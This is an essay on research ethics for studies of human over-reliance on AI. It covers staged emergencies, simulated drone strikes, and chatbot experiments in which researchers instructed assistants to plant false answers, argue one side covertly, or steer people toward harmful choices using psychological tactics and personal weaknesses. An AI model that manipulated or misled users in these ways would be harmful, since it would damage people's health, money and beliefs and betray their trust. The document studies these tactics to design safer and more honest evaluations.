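The market replay would be the easiest of these tasks to run honestly. The developer could choose two real funds, one steady and one volatile, and describe their past returns without naming them. It would truthfully tell participants that a computer will pick a past year at random, work out how their plan would have done that year, and pay them by the published rules. A participant could lose at most 50 cents to bad advice. The developer would pay no more than the $3 per person it had already offered, and the programming would take perhaps a day.

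The developer would have a little less control, because real returns don't divide neatly into good and bad years and a few participants might recognize a fund from its history. But the draw could not distort the measurement, since the computer would pick the year only after participants had decided.

Participants are still deceived about what their choices do if a developer promises real consequences and then pays everyone the maximum whatever they choose, though this is kinder than keeping the money. If the developer wants larger stakes on the same budget, it can announce that it will carry out the choices of one participant in ten, chosen at random, with ten times the money. With 1,200 participants, $30 each for 120 of them costs the same as $3 each for everyone.

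Real donations would cost the developer no more, since it has promised the bonus anyway and only has to send some of it to charity. Bonuses for the 1,362 Americans in the policy study totaled $4,086, whether participants kept the money or gave it away. Participants could also leave the browser and look up the charities. Some would come across arguments against the chatbot's position, which would weaken the measured effect, but the same thing happens to people who use chatbots at home.

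The harder objection to using real donations is that manipulation would send money to political groups. In the DeepMind studies, the sum would have been small. If the raw percentages reflect the model's effect, it produced about 60 extra donors across the three countries, each giving up at most a bonus of a few dollars. The model also argued for each policy with some people and against it with others, which means much of the money would have canceled out.

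The developer could reduce the harm further by telling participants at the start that it will ask them to confirm their decisions at the end. It would send the money only after the debriefing, when donors know the chatbot was steering them. A participant who knows she can reconsider may give more freely, so her first decision would have slightly lower stakes than a final one. But the developer would learn how many people change their minds once they know about the steering, which it could not learn from a fake donation.

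Real versions of the other two tasks would be worse than fake ones.

| Task | Honest version | What the developer loses | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market replay | Real past returns and real payouts | Neatly designed funds | A loss of 50 cents |
| Donation | Real charities on both sides, with confirmation after the debriefing | Control over what people already think of the charities | A few dollars to a cause the donor would not otherwise support |
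| Petition | A question about whether they would sign | A public commitment | None, whereas a real petition would give lawmakers manipulated signatures |
| Supplement | A harmless product, such as a book or a box of tea | Evidence about health decisions | A product nobody wanted |

A developer should not let a chatbot it has told to manipulate people sell them real sleeping tablets. The book study by Salvi and colleagues shows that an evaluation can use a real product when the worst outcome is a book the participant doesn't enjoy, but how people choose a book is a poor guide to how they choose a treatment. For health, an openly hypothetical question may be the best measure available. The DeepMind results suggest that people will overstate how much they would act on a changed preference, so the developer should treat their answers as an upper estimate.

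Small stakes, even when honestly described, may not show how people behave when they have more to lose. Someone who risks a dollar casually may be much more careful with retirement savings. King cautions that the behavior seen in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior elsewhere, and writes that Google is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Inventing bigger prizes would be the wrong way to do this, because the larger the promised sum, the more a participant may plan around it and the more she loses when she learns that it doesn't exist.

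### The robot in the smoke

Some reliance researchers have staged danger instead, because people may follow a machine more readily when they are frightened and short of time. In the best-known case, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot," which led each volunteer to a conference room to complete a survey and read a magazine article. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

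Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot lit up in red, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs, was in the other direction.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it perform badly. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89 percent, which would still be alarming. The researchers then tried other robot failures on small groups. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the way they had come in.

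This is one of the better arguments for stakes deception. The researchers had expected people to abandon a robot that had proved unreliable, and people had done so in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, according to Georgia Tech. Anyone relying on those simulations would have thought that building occupants would protect themselves from a faulty robot. But the experiment differed from the simulations in other ways besides the smoke. The volunteers had a physical robot in front of them, in a building they didn't necessarily know, and had been told at the start to follow the robot.

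The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some of the researchers' explanations. Participants may have known that they weren't in real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The first explanation creates a dilemma for anyone who defends the method. Either the volunteers believed in the fire and the researchers frightened them, or they didn't and the researchers lied to them without getting the realistic behavior that was supposed to justify the lie. Telling which happened requires knowing how frightened the volunteers were, but Georgia Tech gives no figures on this and does not describe a debriefing.

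### Killing in an announced simulation

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a graver decision and told participants that the drone strikes they would run were simulated. They also showed participants pictures of children and of the damage a strike can do. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried, hear a robot's opinion, answer again, and decide whether to fire a missile.

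The robot's opinion was random. When it disagreed, the 135 undergraduates in the first experiment reversed their answer 58 percent of the time, and the 423 people in the second, online experiment did so 67 percent of the time. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. When the robot agreed, hardly anybody changed their answer.

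The participants knew that nobody would die, but they don't seem to have treated the task as a game. They were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies," as one would expect of people reluctant to kill. They also reported taking the task seriously, though in the online experiment this is partly circular, because the researchers excluded people who said they had not.

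The university's ethics board approved both experiments, and the researchers obtained consent and debriefed everyone. They report no measure of distress but write that the task "could not be described as particularly stressful." That is good for the participants, but it means the experiments can't show how fear affects reliance.

The study was honest about the stakes but misled participants about the advice. The robot said it could process the images, which was false, and that it might make mistakes, which was true. This matters for the conclusion that people "overtrust" AI. Participants were unsure of their own memory, received no feedback, and had been told that their partner could analyze the pictures, so deferring to it was fairly reasonable. Deferring was a mistake because the robot could not analyze the pictures, a fact the researchers had concealed. They could have avoided this problem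 by using a real image classifier with a known error rate and telling participants the rate.

People may also react differently when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants' written explanations often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not describe themselves that way, so observing their behavior is more informative, even in a simulation.

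### When fear rules out a staged emergency

The University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) gives staging a false emergency and covertly observing people's reactions as an example of deception with potentially adverse effects, and requires high-risk review for it. Neither this rule nor the APA code's limit on severe emotional distress bans every staged emergency, so a review board still has to decide how much fear a study may cause.

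Debriefing can address most effects of deception, but it comes too late to prevent fear. A saver can learn that a claim about a fund was false before she invests anything. Someone who thought for two minutes that she might die in a corridor has already had that experience by the time a researcher explains the deception. Frightened people may also do things that researchers can't control, such as run, fall, break a window, call the fire department or go back to look for a friend. Robinette and colleagues had support from the university's fire safety office, which should be a minimum for any study of this kind.

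A fake alarm can also do harm after the study. Georgia Tech notes that people often fail to leave buildings when a fire alarm sounds. A volunteer who learns that one alarm was a researcher's trick has a new reason to ignore later alarms, and she could die if one is real.

A board should therefore refuse a staged emergency if participants must believe that they or someone else may die and have not agreed beforehand to be frightened. In such a study, treating participants worse produces better data. A brief startle is different, particularly if the researchers warn in the consent form that something alarming may happen and exclude people with heart conditions or a history of panic attacks. But they can't rely on screening alone, because a student who escaped a house fire as a child may not think to mention it when she signs up for a survey about robots.

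### What a drill could show instead

Designers can learn much of what they want to know, such as whether one sign is clearer than another, without frightening participants. Robinette and Howard's *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* compared two robot designs by having 15 volunteers each complete seven scenarios in a three-dimensional simulation. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) used a simulated building with an animated crowd and found that people were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd when it explained its directions.

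Simulations are weaker evidence about how many people would follow a robot in a real fire. In *The Development of Overtrust*, trusting a robot put a fictional cat's life at risk, and the researchers acknowledge that people might have chosen differently for their own pet. Participants who didn't trust the robot did face one small real consequence, having to watch an annoying video of a car trip. Holbrook and colleagues recommend virtual reality for future studies. It could make a simulation more gripping, and a participant who finds it too much can take off the headset.

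An announced drill would come closer to the fire experiment. Researchers could invite people to do ordinary tasks with a guide robot in a building on five visits over a month, and tell them that one visit will include an evacuation exercise with harmless smoke. When the alarm sounds, volunteers will assume that it is probably the exercise but won't be certain, much like office workers who hear a fire alarm. The drill keeps the physical robot, the smoke and the time pressure, and nobody has to lie. First-aid courses already use actors who pretend convincingly to be hurt, and the students know they are acting. A developer could use the same method to test whether people follow a chatbot's bad advice about a collapsed stranger.

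If most people in the drill follow a robot they have just seen fail, the designers already know that they can't rely on people to notice its mistakes. If hardly anyone follows it, the designers still don't know how people would act when truly afraid, and the 2016 result gives them good reason to worry. They could assume that people would follow a faulty robot in a fire and build one that shuts down when it is unsure of the way, which would protect people whatever another experiment found.

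## May an evaluation have an AI mislead people on purpose?

In a simulated fire, researchers had a robot give people bad directions to see who would follow them. Chatbot researchers run similar tests that are easier to stage. They plant errors in an assistant's answers, have it argue only one side of a question, or give it a hidden reason to recommend the worse option. A participant who believes the assistant may leave the study with a false idea about her health or money.

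### Why some of the advice has to be wrong

An evaluation can detect over-reliance only if some of the AI's advice is wrong. If an AI medical assistant never makes a mistake, people who check each answer get the same perfect score as people who accept every answer unread.

Researchers can warn participants that some of the assistant's answers are wrong, though, as long as they conceal which ones. A teacher can tell a class that two of the ten sums on the board are wrong, and the pupils still have to find them. Participants who are warned will look harder for errors, so they will probably rely on the assistant less, but researchers can still measure how much they rely on it.

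Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, ran a test fairly close to this. They told 599 Americans that the study was about how well people judge the accuracy of AI-written text, which at least suggests that some of it might be inaccurate. Each person saw 18 questions on subjects like health, law and finance, and seven to nine of the answers were false. The researchers had told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to change important facts while keeping the answers believable. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale. The average false answer still scored near the middle of the scale, so the task isn't trivially easy even for people who know they are judging accuracy.

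The researchers were actually studying refusals. For most participants, the assistant declined to answer two or four of the questions, and they were less satisfied with these refusals than with false answers. Hiding this purpose did little harm. The false answers matter more, since participants read nearly 4,700 of them in total. In the debriefing, the researchers told participants that some answers had been false but corrected only one example, about whether American lawyers may lie for their clients. They also gave a crisis helpline number, but someone who had just read a false answer about health needed the correct answer more. Because the researchers had prepared every answer in advance, they could easily have given each participant a list of the false answers that person had seen, with corrections.

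### Hidden incentives and one-sided advice

Researchers can't list the errors in advance when they give an assistant a goal and let it choose how to reach it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a suspiciously cheap product that probably didn't exist or taking all the blame for a problem.

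Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. One assistant was neutral, and another had a hidden instruction to steer people toward a particular harmful option. A third had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, about 60 percent of people's choices shifted in a harmful direction after they talked with either manipulative assistant. The figure for the neutral assistant was 28 percent in the paper's results and 36 percent in its abstract. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42 percent for the manipulative assistants and 13 percent for the neutral one.

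The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates, much as in Google DeepMind's studies. Most participants also described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

Shen and colleagues tested hidden incentives on 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a person's belief would shift in the harmful direction. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the incentive, asked participants how morally wrong it was and debriefed them. They didn't ask participants to rate their beliefs again, so the study can't show whether revealing the incentive undid the shift.

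In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral chatbot about little-known topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), and about how to divide a city budget. Participants tended to move toward a biased chatbot's side, even when that side opposed their own party's. For example, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average. The researchers told people beforehand only that they would be using AI. At the end, they disclosed the possible bias and offered to remove people from the study, but nobody accepted.

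In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang went furthest in making the content harmless. They told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts in the scenario had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, although it had instructions not to disagree with them openly. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 percent rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5 percent of those who had first rejected it later approved it. No comparison group decided twice without talking to the assistant, so some of the change might have happened anyway, but people were much more likely to switch toward the assistant's position than away from it.

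| Study | What people knew beforehand | Debriefing | What they might take away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabour and colleagues | The study was about personalized AI help with decisions | Full, with the best option in each scenario and why others were harmful | Little, if they understood the debriefing |
| Shen and colleagues | The scenario was fictional, and some details would come later | Full, including the hidden incentive | Beliefs about work, money, privacy or AI |
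| Fisher and colleagues | They would use AI | Disclosed the possible bias, with a chance to withdraw | Opinions on real political topics |
| Yazan and colleagues | The scenario was fictional | None | Doubts about experts, or trust in AI |
| Nahar and colleagues | They would judge the accuracy of AI answers | Disclosed the false answers but corrected only a sample | False claims about health, law or finance |

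### Is fiction a reason not to debrief?

Yazan and colleagues acknowledge deceiving participants by omission, by not telling them about the assistant's one-sided instructions. They gave no debriefing, and they explain that the city, the barrier and the budget were fictional, so the persuasion targeted no real belief or decision.

This argument has some merit. Nobody will ever vote on StormShield, and the assistant offered opinions about it, not false claims about real floods. Telling people about the deception might also make them suspicious of the next study, as Epley and Huff found. But debriefing has purposes besides correcting false beliefs, and using a fictional topic prevents only some of those beliefs.

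A participant can remember how she reasoned about Harborview even after she forgets the scenario itself. If the assistant convinced her that experts inflate their risk estimates, she can apply that idea to a real flood budget in her own town. In the conspiracy studies by Costello and colleagues, an AI that promoted one theory also raised belief in theories it had not discussed, so persuasion can spread to other beliefs. The flood researchers asked only about confidence in the fictional experts' evaluation, so they can't tell whether this happened in their study.

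She may also leave with too much trust in AI, and using AI more may not correct this quickly. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had 162 people do three tasks with a language model. They described the model accurately to a third of them, as better than it was to another third, and as worse than it was to the rest. Before starting, people who read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at about 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those who read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The study covered only one session, so the gap might disappear in a month.

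Participants may also feel wronged if they discover the deception later. The flood study is public, and StormShield is a distinctive name. A participant who comes across the article will learn that the assistant had instructions to argue against the experts, and may reasonably ask why nobody told her. She had 14 days to request the deletion of her data, but she didn't know about those instructions then, and they might have made her want it deleted.

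The fictional setting also limited what the study could measure. Neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer, so the researchers could see that people deferred to the assistant but not whether doing so was a mistake. Sabour and colleagues found a better compromise. They also invented their products, but gave each scenario a budget and requirements that made one option the best. Researchers can therefore test people with wrong advice in a fictional setting.

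Fictional content justifies a shorter debriefing. Two sentences would have been enough for the flood study: "We told the assistant to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It would have done so no matter how good their evidence was." Reading them would have added about ten seconds to a study that typically took 12 minutes.

### A medical assistant that is wrong one time in five

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people would follow bad medical advice from an AI assistant. It asks 500 participants 20 questions each, such as whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. For each question, participants answer alone, read the assistant's advice and answer again. The developer has made the assistant give wrong advice on four of the questions. It could tell participants nothing about this, tell them that AI can make mistakes, or tell them that it has planted some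 errors.

If the test gives no warning that the advice may be wrong, a participant will probably assume somebody has checked it. She agreed to try out a health assistant but not to read false medical claims, and she might take the two painkillers that evening. Measured reliance will probably be highest in this version. Commercial chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes, so a test without one doesn't match ordinary use either, though developers may think it is the most realistic version.

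The notice "AI can make mistakes" is true and matches ordinary use, but it is a misleading basis for consent because a participant who reads it will expect a few accidental errors, not many that the developer chose. The notice also may not change her behavior much. Costello and colleagues warned people that information in their study might not be accurate, and an AI promoting conspiracy theories still raised belief in them by more than 13 points, although the study had no unwarned group for comparison. A more prominent notice might do more, since Nahar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warnings helped people recognize false answers.

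The third notice could read, "We have planted errors in some of the answers, so do not act on any of them until you see our corrections." The participant then knows what she is agreeing to, and the developer withholds only which answers are wrong. But she will look for errors in a way that a patient at home would not.

It is uncertain how much this lowers reliance, because the evidence comes from other kinds of warning. Orchinik and Rand found that telling people AI models can push one side roughly halved political persuasion, but Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed the chatbot's bias were influenced no less than people who didn't. However, noticing a bias halfway through a conversation is different from hearing about it at the start, and the people who noticed may already have differed from the others. In Morabito and colleagues' study, people inventing funny acronyms stuck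 less closely to the model's wording when they thought they had a weaker model. This suggests that lowering expectations can make people more independent, at least on a task where they have ideas of their own.

The developer should measure how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones, because the wrong answers alone don't show whether telling people about planted errors makes them better at judging advice or only more suspicious. Suppose people who aren't told about the errors accept 85 percent of the right answers and 65 percent of the wrong ones. If people who are told accept 65 percent of the right answers and 45 percent of the wrong ones, the notice has made them more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they accept 80 percent and 45 percent, it has made them better at telling the two apart.

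The third notice is the right default. As with the warned savers, a high figure from people who are on their guard is enough to show that the assistant needs to change. If the developer also needs the figure for unsuspecting people, it can use mistakes the assistant makes on its own. An assistant that is wrong 2 percent of the time would need ten times as many answers to produce the same number of errors, but participants would get no more bad advice than ordinary users do.

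The developer should also choose errors that would do little harm if a participant remembered them. Wrongly telling someone to see a doctor about a mild cold is less harmful than wrongly telling them a double dose is safe. But testing only overcautious errors wouldn't show how people respond to dangerous ones, so the developer could test those with an invented drug and a short leaflet that gives the correct dose.

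Corrections have to be specific, whichever notice the developer uses. The developer's 500 participants would read 2,000 false answers. If they believed half of them, and corrections worked about as well as Greenspan and Loftus's corrections did for details of a filmed theft, a general admission that some answers were false would leave around 700 false beliefs a week later. A debriefing that named each error and explained how such mistakes arise would leave about 180. Medical claims may be easier or harder to correct than memories of a video, but the difference is large enough to justify printing the list of errors.

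Better still, the developer could show participants the right answer to each question as soon as they have given their final answer. This would also reach people who quit halfway. But participants would learn how often the assistant is wrong and rely on it less as they went on, so the developer should compare early questions with late ones.

### Misleading people with true statements

Forbidding the assistant to say anything false would remove less of the problem than a developer might expect. When Sabour and colleagues classified the assistant's replies by tactic, fewer than 4 percent involved fabricated information. The assistant far more often made an option sound pleasant or drew attention away from its drawbacks.

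Suppose a medicine prevents 20 strokes and causes five serious bleeds for every 1,000 people who take it. An assistant told to discourage people from taking it can describe the bleeds accurately and leave out the strokes it prevents. A careful participant could catch a false claim by looking it up, but if she looks up the bleeding risk, she will find that the assistant was right and may trust it more as a result.

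A one-sided argument is not deceptive when people know it is one-sided, as they do with a defense lawyer's closing speech. But people often ask chatbots for explanations. In Fisher and colleagues' opinion task, about 81 percent of participants' first questions asked what the topic was. If someone asks "What is covenant marriage?" and gets a case for one side that looks like an explanation, she has a false belief about what she is reading.

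Researchers should therefore treat the selective use of true statements as content deception whenever they present the assistant as a neutral source. In the debriefing, they then have to tell participants what the assistant left out, such as the 20 strokes. For the flood barrier, they could have shown participants how the experts might have answered each of the assistant's arguments.

### People who are easier to mislead

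Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported a current physical or mental illness. This is a sensible protection, but it works only if people know they are ill and are willing to say so. The financial decisions included one about a weight-loss medication, and the emotional ones included a scenario about low self-esteem, so someone with an undiagnosed eating disorder could pass the screening and then encounter one of these topics, whichever group they were in.

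Successfully excluding vulnerable people creates a second problem, since they may be the ones an assistant influences most. Even in this screened sample, participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in the financial decisions. The researchers tested many traits at once, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a study of healthy volunteers will make a manipulative assistant look safer than it is.

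That doesn't justify deceiving more vulnerable people. Researchers can instead have clinicians judge how dangerous an assistant's replies are, using archived messages from depressed people or invented ones. If the developer still needs to know how such people respond, it can recruit them openly, tell them about the planted errors, limit the questions to an illness they don't have, and correct each answer immediately.

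Using participants' personal information makes the problem worse. Sabour and colleagues gave the assistants each participant's personality scores and told the manipulative assistants to consider the weaknesses associated with those scores. Shen and colleagues gave some of their assistants participants' answers about their personality, values and life goals, and the consent form described these only as questionnaires. A person who admits on a form that she worries a lot has not agreed to let a chatbot use this against her. The flood researchers handled this better because they told people in the personalized groups that the assistant would use their occupation and hobbies.

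Participants can also choose topics that put them at risk of harm. Shen and colleagues let people pick a question they might really ask, and one of the choices was "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to." Lonely people are the most likely to pick it. For that question, the hidden incentive was to make people depend on the assistant, so in the harmful version, a lonely person could get a chatbot that encouraged her to rely on it instead of on friends. Researchers could avoid this by assigning topics at random and letting people decline any that feel too personal. They could also use the loneliness question only in the version in which the assistant tries to help.
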